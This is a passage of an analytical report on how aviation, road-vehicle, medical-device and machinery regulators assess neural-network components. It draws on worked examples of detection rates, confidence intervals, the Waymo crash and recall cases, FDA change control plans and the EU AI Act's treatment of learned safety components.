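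The extra unit exists because checking items separately can miss an error that arises between them. Suppose the resizing program in the aircraft blurs images slightly more than the one that prepared the training images. The program and the chip each meet their own requirements, but the network receives images unlike those it learned from. Only a test of the whole constituent would reveal the loss in performance.

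Engineers first define a constituent's requirements and architecture and check that they are correct and complete. They then prepare the data, build and train the model, and verify the data, the processing and the model against the requirements. After that, DO-178C and DO-254 apply to the software and hardware as before. The severity of a failure determines which objectives an applicant has to meet at each step and what records it has to produce. The number of objectives was still changing in the August 2025 draft.

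The guidelines are late. In August 2025, after a first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish them in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report gave a later date, the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December, and there has been no sign of publication since. The worked examples have been delayed further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first users will probably have to work without them. A gap analysis for reinforcement learning is also due in June 2027.

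This matters for EASA's rules, because NPA 2025-07 refers to the draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried the document would come too late to support its rulemaking. EASA's proposal also covers unsupervised learning, for which the first issue offers no method. After publication, each authority still has to accept the document as a means of compliance, and can change it when it does, as the FAA did with ASTM's standards for small aeroplanes.

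### Evidence about the process or about the model

The FAA's own objection is that the guidelines put more emphasis on how developers build a model than on evaluating the model they install. The FAA's six characteristics mostly describe the finished product.

If a supplier's network detected a person in all of 300,000 test encounters, it would look very good on the FAA's measures. But if the supplier had lost its training records, the network would fail under the draft guidelines, because nobody could verify the data or the training.

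The FAA's case is reasonable, because there is still little experience of how reliably a careful process produces a good network. Two teams can follow the same steps and get networks of different quality. But a test result also depends on facts found only in the records, such as whether the same labellers prepared the training and test images, or who could have planted a hidden trigger in the data.

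The kind of evidence that should carry more weight therefore depends on the component. For the cruise-level adviser, the old algorithm provides an independent check on every answer, so the training records add fairly little. For a camera network, records are needed to establish the quality of the test itself. The two positions also differ less than they seem to, because the draft guidelines require developers to verify the trained model, and the FAA asked Collins about its training data and tools.

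If the authorities don't converge, a company may have to prepare both sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost would keep useful systems out of aircraft. They propose joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the US and the EU recognise each other's certification findings.

### Correct software that makes mistakes

One of the drafters' slides describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same slide equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These points are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the model as a program that does what it should, while the second allows it to fail at an acceptable rate.

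The two are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, including the threshold. A detector that misses 1 person in 200,000 would then be correct, because its limit is 1 in 100,000. But the verdict depends on a statistical test. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of missing no one in 300,000 encounters, so the same network could be judged correct after one test and incorrect after the next.

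A further problem is that a detector can stay within the threshold even if it fails every time in a particular situation. Suppose it never recognises a person carrying a ladder, and such people make up 1 encounter in 200,000. If it misses hardly anyone else, it still meets the threshold. In conventional software, a wrong answer that recurs whenever the same situation does is a defect, however rare the situation. The slides contain a possible solution, since they allow a model to be qualified with open problem reports, which record known defects that the developers have not fixed. The applicant could report that the detector misses people carrying ladders and explain why the risk is tolerable, for example because ground crews don't carry ladders across taxiways. The guidelines would still need to define when a group of misses counts as a defect and when it is part of the permitted error.

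The choice also affects the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Engineers give a camera or a brake valve a failure rate, but for conventional software they rely on the development assurance level. A detector that only just meets its limit fails once in a million hours. An engineer who treats the detector as correct software would leave that rate out of the calculation, while one who judges it against a threshold would add the rate to those of the camera and the brakes. The runway alignment study left open how to assign a failure probability to a network, and until the guidelines cover this, applicants will have to agree on a method with the authority for each project.

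## What road vehicle regulators accept

Road regulators mostly look at how the finished vehicle behaves, whereas aviation authorities want to know how developers trained a network. When road regulators check a vehicle depends on the country. In EU countries and others that issue approvals under UN rules, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates if the vehicles turn out to be dangerous.

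### Approval before sale, recall after it

The pedestrian detector falls under ordinary braking rules in both systems. In Europe, a technical service tests the car against UN Regulation 152 on emergency braking. As first adopted, its pedestrian test uses a dummy that crosses at 5 km/h in daylight. The American equivalent, FMVSS 127, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, also includes tests in darkness, but the carmaker declares that its own car complies. Neither regulation's tests include a pushchair, so a detector that gives the woman in the dark coat a score of 0.3 could pass both.

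These tests cover a driver's aid, and the United States has no federal standard for cars that drive themselves. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, explains that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. A test with a dummy at a stated speed meets that requirement, but a safety case hardly does. NHTSA therefore relies on its power over defects that pose an "unreasonable risk", which it uses mainly after cars are on the road. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027.

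### UN Regulation 185, step by step

The UN's main text on self-driving vehicles is Regulation 185. It has a counterpart, Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to two agreements on vehicle rules. The UN's vehicle forum voted for both on 24 June 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part and unanimously backed Regulation 185. Parties to that agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted for Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and lets each country decide what to put into its own law.

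Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no authority can grant an approval under it. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 parties six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object.

To turn the example car into a driverless taxi with the same camera and radar, the carmaker would go through four steps.

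1. **Audit.** The authority examines the company's safety management system, which covers development, production and the years on the road. Auditors check, for example, who may decide to release a new network and what qualifies them to do so.
2. **Safety case.** The carmaker describes the streets, weather and light in which the taxi will operate, and argues from evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.
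3. **Tests.** The carmaker combines simulation, track tests and drives on public roads, and has to show that its simulator is credible. The authority can demand more evidence or run confirmatory tests of its own.
4. **Reporting in service.** The taxi records safety-relevant data. The carmaker notifies the authority of critical events quickly and reports wider trends at intervals.

Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The driving requirements are qualitative; for example, the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision".

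The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. A proposal for the guidance document leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this benchmark. The forum expects to adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect. Britain has also pointed out that the text lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

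The carmaker therefore has to choose its own limit, and it cannot reuse the old one for a driverless taxi. The old limit of 1 missed encounter in 100,000 was based on the assumption that nine in ten drivers would brake in time by themselves. Without a driver, the camera and radar together may miss only 1 encounter in a million to keep to one night-time collision per 10 million hours. Demonstrating this takes 3 million encounters without a miss. An assessor who accepted the old test report for the driverless taxi would be accepting ten times the risk.

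The regulation has no separate requirements for learned components, and the mandate for its second phase keeps it "performance based and technology neutral". But the working group has put end-to-end systems, in which a single model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision, on its list for that phase. Japan's paper on these systems raises the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and of finding the cause of an accident. Draft amendments are due by January 2029. A separate group on AI in vehicles is still writing a reference document and asks for an extension to June 2027 in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*.

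### The other rules

| Rules | What the authority judges | Requirements specific to learned components |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, driverless vehicles | Management system, safety concept, traffic scenarios, simulation tools, data from use | None among those listed in its recitals |
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | Audit, physical tests, credibility of simulation | None |
| UN Regulation 156, software updates | The company's process for updates | None, but a retrained network is an update |
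| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | None |
| China's planned mandatory standard | Detailed requirements and standard test scenarios | None in the published accounts |

The EU acted before the UN with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which lets authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It follows much the same steps as Regulation 185, but also sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that the manufacturer has to consider.

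It also gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours, but manufacturers may justify a different measure. By the rule of three, showing that rate directly would take 30 million hours without a death. The carmaker's criterion for the pedestrian detector is one night-time collision in 10 million hours, so if every such collision were fatal, this hazard alone would reach the indicative rate.

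UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. The safety argument therefore depends partly on the driver, and the car has to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. A car whose network misses a cyclist can still be approved if the driver is likely to notice the cyclist in time. This reasoning fails when the driver is inattentive, as the operator was in the Tempe crash.

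Under UN Regulation 156, the carmaker needs an audited process for deciding whether a software update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the carmaker has to go back to the authority before installing the update. Retraining the pedestrian detector on more images of pushchairs counts as such an update, and it might also change how the car brakes in the approval tests. The regulation largely leaves the carmaker to recognise this and does not specify how many encounters to retest.

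The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system" that would sit alongside existing management systems and cover data, training, verification and changes to the model. One aim is to avoid requiring a new approval for each model update. This would be the first UN vehicle rule to directly cover how a neural network is developed. However, a good development process does not show that an updated network still recognises, for example, children in raincoats. Dropping the new approvals would be easier to defend if the audit also included a fixed set of tests that every retrained network has to pass.

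Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company is then responsible for how it drives. The government's safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes it an offence for the company to withhold safety information. This matters for learned components because an inspector cannot tell from the car alone how many candidate networks failed before one passed. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

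Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's mandatory standards will build on the UN text with more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which hand control back to a person on request, and Level 4 systems, which need no such person within their operational design domain. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reported in June that the standard had been drafted and was awaiting approval. It includes standardised test scenarios, which make cars easier to compare. But developers will also train on them, so passing them will soon be weak evidence of how a car performs on unfamiliar streets.

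### An approved system

In December 2021 Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives by itself in slow motorway traffic. It was the first approval under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. At first Drive Pilot worked only up to 60 km/h. The driver could look away from the road but had to take over when asked.

Regulation 157 models how a competent driver responds when another car cuts in ahead. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to react, and then 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. The system must avoid every collision that this driver would avoid.

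If a Drive Pilot car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h, the gap closes at 5.6 metres a second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver starts braking, and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The system therefore has to avoid a collision if the initial gap was at least 10 metres. An assessor can test this on a track without knowing whether the system uses a neural network.

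This worked because the task was narrow. Motorways have no junctions, and pedestrians are rare on them. Nobody has an equivalent model for every situation in a city, which helps to explain why Regulation 185 uses a safety case instead of a formula like the one in Regulation 157. Slides from the European Commission also describe an exemption for new functions that conflict with existing rules. The evidence again concerns the vehicle, since the applicant has to prove with test results that it is at least as safe as the rules require.

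### Crash rates of driverless taxis

The most extensive published evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the company, covers all its driving without a person at the wheel up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes per mile, taken from the reports that NHTSA requires, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, taken from police records. It weights the human rates towards the places where the taxis drive most.

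Crashes that injured a pedestrian were 92% less common than for human drivers. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

People often fail to report crashes to the police, while Waymo must report almost all of its crashes. The Waymo team corrected for this with an official estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by a factor of 1.47. Critics can dispute the estimate, but without any correction the reduction for pedestrians would still be about 88%.

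A more serious problem is that the human average used for comparison includes drunk drivers and old cars without emergency braking. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. But a taxi can be safer than the average driver and still less safe than the competent and careful driver in Regulation 185, and neither study compares the taxis with that driver.

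Waymo employees wrote the first study and helped with the second. The crash reports are public, so outsiders can check the crash counts, but the mileage comes from the company. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require the miles driven with every crash report, because crash counts alone cannot show whether a system is safe. NHTSA has instead proposed renewing its reporting rules in a reduced form.

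The study also doesn't support any conclusion about deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths would be little evidence that the taxis are safer. No federal rule requires any of this evidence, so the taxis could begin operating without a federal regulator accepting it.

### Gates, school buses and a child

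In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo taxis that had driven into gates, chains and other obstacles that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. A year later Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions, none of which caused injuries. The remedy was a software update that the cars had already received.

The cars had no broken parts, so in ISO's terms the problem was a functional insufficiency, with a thin chain as the triggering condition. American law still treats it as a defect. The investigators did not have to establish whether the network had failed to detect the chain or the planning software had ignored it, because the cars hit the chain in either case.

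Waymo's school bus recall shows the limits of this approach. In October 2025 NHTSA began to investigate reports that Waymo taxis had passed stopped school buses that had their lights flashing. Waymo changed its software in November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update. NHTSA asked Waymo for details of the system and evidence about the fix. For a learned component, that evidence has to come from new encounters with school buses, and NHTSA has no standard for how many are enough.

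In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo reported that the taxi had braked from 17 mph to under 6, and that its model predicted an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison doesn't settle that question, because its model takes the taxi's speed before the child appeared as given, as the model in Regulation 157 does. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

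### Is it enough to judge the vehicle?

Regulators have good reasons to concentrate on the vehicle rather than its neural networks. The vehicle is what injures people, and a weak camera network may do no harm if a radar makes up for it. A rule about networks would also become outdated quickly, and it is hard to say what it should contain, because nobody can convert a certified robustness radius or a count of neurons covered in testing into an expected number of injuries. Crash rates already measure the harm the public cares about.

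The objection is that an authority sees only a few hundred situations before approval. If a taxi passes 300 staged crossing tests, the rule of three supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the taxi's required limit. The rest of the evidence has to come from the carmaker's records or from driving on the road.

Larger fleets encounter rare problems sooner. If 1,000 taxis each drive 10 hours a day and have 0.1 night-time encounters an hour, as assumed for the example car, the fleet has 1,000 encounters a day. If their shared network cannot recognise people with pushchairs, who make up 1 encounter in 1,000, the first collision comes on about the first day. If the network fails only in a situation that makes up 1 encounter in 10 million, the fleet would take about 27 years to meet it, while a million such cars would meet it about every ten days. A slow rollout therefore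 exposes common failures while few people are at risk, but rare ones appear mostly after the company has expanded, when every car has them.

Near misses could give earlier warning. In a paper for the UN group, the European Commission tested such indicators on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead was the better of the two indicators it reported. It would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But the indicator does not work for people the car fails to detect, such as the woman in the dark coat.

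It therefore seems right for regulators to set the goal for the vehicle but still require evidence about the network for hazards that are too rare to test and too serious to discover on the road. For the taxi, that would include the miss rate for each group of pedestrians, the origin of the labels, and the results of every network the carmaker tried and rejected. Regulation 185 allows an authority to ask for all of this as part of the safety case but does not oblige the carmaker to offer it, so whether the authority gets it depends largely on having staff who know what to ask for.

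Consumer Reports fears that safety cases in the United States could become self-attestation that nobody reviews, and wants independent experts to examine them. Mutual recognition creates a related risk under the UN system, because a car approved by the least demanding authority can be sold in every participating country.

Britain has also raised the possibility that an authority could approve the driving system as a separate unit, as it already does with tyres and lamps. A company that supplies the same trained system to five carmakers would then face one thorough assessment instead of five partial ones. The British paper notes that it is hard to divide the requirements between the system and the car, that suppliers may withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility after a crash could be unclear.

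## What regulators accept for medical devices and machinery

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants to know the error rate of a neural network in a medical device, because there is little else to assess in software that reads scans. A road authority can approve a car without knowing its network's error rate. The European rules for industrial machines, which change in January 2027, rely more on conventional safeguards around the learned component.

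### Routes to the American market

The FDA had authorised 1,614 devices that use AI by September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). A device reaches the market by one of three routes, depending on how risky and how new it is.

| Route | What the maker has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | 1,553 |
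| De Novo | A new kind of device with low to moderate risk is safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Clinical evidence shows that a high-risk device is safe and effective | 21 |

About 96% of the devices went through the 510(k) route, which does not require a new clinical trial. The maker compares its device with an older one, called the predicate. Small losses in performance can add up along a chain of such comparisons. If each device is allowed to find 2 percentage points fewer cases than its predicate, the fifth successor of a device that finds 92% of cases could find 82%.

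In October 2025 a petitioner asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) premarket notification under certain conditions. The FDA refused in a letter of 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives the agency's reasons: performance varies between devices, false results can do harm, and monitoring after sale has limits.

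### Evidence of diagnostic performance

Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags suspected bleeding in CT scans of the head (the software and its figures are invented). The company first tests the software alone on 400 scans that experts have classified, 200 with bleeding and 200 without. The software flags 190 of the scans with bleeding, a sensitivity of 95%, and leaves 180 of the scans without bleeding unflagged, a specificity of 90%. With 200 bleeding cases, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is about 91%.

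In this test, nine in ten alarms are correct. In a hospital where 1 head scan in 20 shows bleeding, 10,000 scans would include 500 with bleeds. The same software would flag 475 of those, along with 950 scans without bleeding, so only one alarm in three would be correct. A reviewer therefore has to know the mix of cases in the test, just as an assessor needs to know the mix of encounters behind the pedestrian detector's miss rate.

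For software that helps a doctor detect or diagnose a disease, the company usually adds a reader study. For example, 15 radiologists might read the same 300 scans with and without the software, several weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. The company then compares how well they separated diseased from healthy cases in the two readings. Software that only moves urgent scans up the queue usually does not need a reader study.

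The FDA also looks at subgroups, such as age, sex and type of scanner. Subgroup results are often weak evidence because the groups are small. If 20 of the 200 bleeds come from an older scanner and the software finds 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on that scanner is 68% to 99%.

IDx-DR, an early De Novo device that the FDA authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor's interpretation. In a study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. It therefore missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease, whereas the pedestrian detector is allowed to miss only one encounter in 100,000. Some of the patients it misses would otherwise have had no eye examination at all, and a missed patient will normally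 be tested again a year later, while a pedestrian must be detected during a single encounter.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what a filing should contain, including the origin of the data, how the developers trained and tested the model, results for subgroups with confidence intervals, and a plan for monitoring performance. It is a draft, and even final guidance doesn't bind companies. The FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its agenda. It could still come soon, since guidance on human factors from the same list became final in 2026. But *CDRH New* (2026), the update log of the FDA's device centre, lists no final version of the AI guidance from June to 24 September.

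By Mesko's count, none of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a paper about how to assess devices that do. One idea is a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how doctors are trained, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The paper is a basis for discussion and sets no requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

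### Few outcome trials, and early recalls

Accuracy on stored scans does not show that a device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

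The search would miss a trial that nobody registered or linked to the device, and most of the other 1,323 devices probably have accuracy tests on stored data. Many also don't diagnose anything. Allyn reports for the Radiological Society of North America that the FDA's radiology devices include software that outlines organs or helps staff take an image. A trial measuring deaths would make little sense for such software. The finding matters more for software that changes treatment, because a more sensitive detector may mostly find bleeds that would have healed on their own.

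Lunde's article recommends that the FDA require companies to register prospective trials before it clears any AI device in its two higher risk classes. The FDA authorised 335 AI devices in 2025, so this could mean several hundred trials a year. Requiring trials only where the software affects treatment decisions would be cheaper and would lose little.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them (6%) had a total of 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

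The lead author told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. That proves little on its own, because the same is true of AI devices overall. The difference in recall rates is better evidence, though companies that pay for a trial may also be more careful in other ways. A recall doesn't mean that anyone was harmed, and for software the remedy is often an update.

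### Section 524B and cybersecurity

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. The maker's filing must include:

- a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for outsiders to report them
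- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, with regular updates for known vulnerabilities and faster ones for critical flaws
- a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

The FDA can refuse to accept a filing that lacks this information. But the law was written for conventional software. The bill of materials for the bleeding detector would name the library that runs the network, so the company would learn quickly if someone found a flaw in it. It would not name the hospitals that supplied the scans or the people who labelled them, so it wouldn't help the company find poisoned training data. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled software partly fills this gap by listing data poisoning, theft of the model and inputs designed to mislead it among the threats to consider.

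A security patch normally needs no new filing, but retraining the network to resist a misleading input may need one, because it can change which bleeds the network detects.

### Approving updates in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company make such changes without returning to the FDA each time. The company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorises both together. The final guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to all three routes, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

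The plan has three parts. For the bleeding detector, which the company trained on scanners from two manufacturers, they might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the network so that it also works on a third manufacturer's scanners |
| Modification protocol | Test it on 400 new scans from those scanners, half with bleeding, from at least five hospitals. Release it only if the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 90% or higher, and if sensitivity on the old scanners falls by no more than 2 points |
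| Impact assessment | More hospitals can use the software. Retraining may make it worse on the old scanners, which the second test should reveal |

If the retrained network finds 190 of the 200 new bleeds, the interval starts at about 91%, and the company can release the update. If it found 95 of only 100 bleeds, the interval would start at about 89%, and the update would fail despite the same measured sensitivity.

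The plan covers only the changes it describes, and those changes must stay within the device's intended use. The company could not use this plan to add tumour detection. It would also need a new submission to loosen the 90% limit after a failed test. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA may ask for revisions before it accepts a plan, and that the guidance has a section on maintaining plans for devices already on sale.

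Another weakness is that the FDA judges the protocol before there are any results, and nobody there has to look at the retrained network before hospitals use it. The company could keep retraining the network and testing it on the same 400 scans until it passes, so a good plan would limit the number of attempts or require new scans for each. The plan also cannot deal with drift that nobody foresaw, such as a change in how hospitals select patients for scans.

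A change control plan specifies a test that every retrained network must pass, whereas the Dutch proposal for auditing carmakers' AI management includes no such test. In June 2026 the FDA went further and published a classification for a type of radiology software whose name includes "With Predetermined Change Control Plan".

### The EU AI Act and regulated products

In the EU, the AI Act classes a learned component as high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or such a product itself, and the relevant law must require an independent body to assess the product. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 15(5) also requires protection against attacks.

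The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component to cover components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and those whose failure or malfunction endangers either. A network that shortens a robot arm's path to save time has no safety purpose, but it still qualifies if its failure could swing the arm into someone. Software that is purely for convenience does not qualify.

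The effect of the high-risk label depends on where Annex I lists the product's law.

| Product | Section of Annex I | Rules for a high-risk learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A | The AI Act's requirements apply directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | B, moved from A in July 2026 | The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
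| Cars and aircraft | B | The Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules for the sector |

The Omnibus postponed the date for products by a year. For high-risk uses outside product law, such as recruitment software, the date is now 2 December 2027. The delay gives standards bodies and national authorities more time to prepare.

### Combining the Act with the Medical Device Regulation

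The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess any device in class IIa or higher. Because the bleeding detector would need this assessment, it would be high-risk under the AI Act.

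The maker goes through one assessment under the medical procedure, in which the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements. For the clinical evaluation, the maker has to show from clinical data that the software's output is accurate and useful for the intended patients. The AI Act adds checks on the model, such as whether the training data represent those patients. Notified bodies for medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act as well.

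The AI Act and the product law both require risk management and a quality system, and the maker can combine the two sets of documents. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where an AI Act requirement need not apply because the product law already gives equal protection.

If the first unit of a device model reaches the market before 2 August 2028, the maker can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company could release a bleeding detector in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for years, while a competitor that retrained its network on better data might have to comply in full. Unfortunately, this gives makers a reason to leave known weaknesses unfixed.

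The Act has its own version of advance approval. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. It is less clear whether this applies to a frozen model that the maker retrains once a year, because the provision refers only to systems that keep learning.

Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European edition of ISO 14971, on risk management, has this status under the Medical Device Regulation. Digital Policy Alert records that EN 18286, on quality management, gained it for the AI Act on 14 October 2026. EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), so it covers how a company organises its work and doesn't specify whether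 a sensitivity of 95% is enough for the bleeding detector. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, lists other published standards that companies will probably use for the Act, but these create no presumption until the Commission cites them.

### Self-evolving safety components in machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but six categories require an independent assessment. According to the European Parliament's summary, two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. Safety components can be software.

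Suppose a factory uses a camera and a neural network to stop a robot arm when someone steps into its working area. The network clearly belongs in the category if it keeps learning from the factory's images, but it is disputed whether a network with frozen parameters does.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the phrase will probably cover most machine-learning components, including frozen ones, because their evolution took place during training and shows in operation. Its shorter summary of the argument describes the test as whether developers trained the system to respond flexibly to new inputs.

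That test seems too broad, because ordinary programs also respond to inputs their authors never saw. The regulation's wording suggests a narrower reading. Under its general principles, which IBF Solutions quotes, manufacturers must consider hazards that arise during the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. A frozen network seems to fall outside this description, because it gives the same output for the same image in its tenth year as on its first day. If legislators had meant to cover every trained model, they could have left out "self-evolving".

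However, the purpose of the rule supports Intertek's position. The recitals justify independent assessment by citing characteristics such as dependence on data and opacity, which a frozen network also has. A small set of mislabelled images can cause either a frozen network or one that keeps learning to miss a worker.

The phrase probably matters beyond the Machinery Regulation, because the AI Act's high-risk label depends on compulsory independent assessment. If a frozen model falls outside the phrase, and no other category covers the machine, the AI requirements due by August 2028 would not apply to it either. The practical difference is smaller for the robot's camera, because the Machinery Regulation puts devices that detect people in a second list. Makers of devices on that list may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover the design, and Intertek (2025)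 notes in another article that no harmonised standards yet fully support the validation of learned behaviour. The manufacturer would therefore need an outside assessor whether or not the phrase covers the frozen model, and a manufacturer with a less clear case would be wise to ask for one.

### Why medicine measures and machinery guards

Engineers usually keep learned components out of a machine's safety functions. A network may control how a robot grips a part, while a fence, a light curtain or a laser scanner with conventional software protects the workers. This arrangement fits the safety standards for machine controls, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, which, as Intertek points out, are written for behaviour that engineers can define, trace and repeat. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set requirements for trained networks, whose behaviour engineers cannot define or trace in this way.

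The safeguard works because a machine has a safe state that doesn't depend on understanding the scene. If anything breaks the light beam, the press stops, and an unnecessary stop delays production by a few seconds. Software that reads CT scans has no equivalent, because flagging every scan would make it useless and flagging none would leave bleeds to be found later, so the only way to check its reading is to have the scan read again.

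The required performance is also easier to measure directly in medicine than in machinery. A stop function at SIL 2 may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, and by the rule of three, showing this directly takes 3 million failure-free hours. Showing that software finds at least 90% of bleeds takes a few hundred scans, which hospitals already have in their archives. Medicine can accept a 90% detection rate, which would be unacceptable for a machine guard, because doctors miss bleeds too and a doctor usually still reads the scan.

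The balance between measured performance and conventional safeguards depends more on the task than on the sector. When medical software acts on the body by itself, its makers also use conventional safeguards, such as a fixed maximum dose in an insulin pump that calculates doses automatically. Mobile robots on a building site can't work behind a fence, so their makers will need the kind of measured detection rates that the FDA asks for, with far lower miss rates than any medical filing has had to show.
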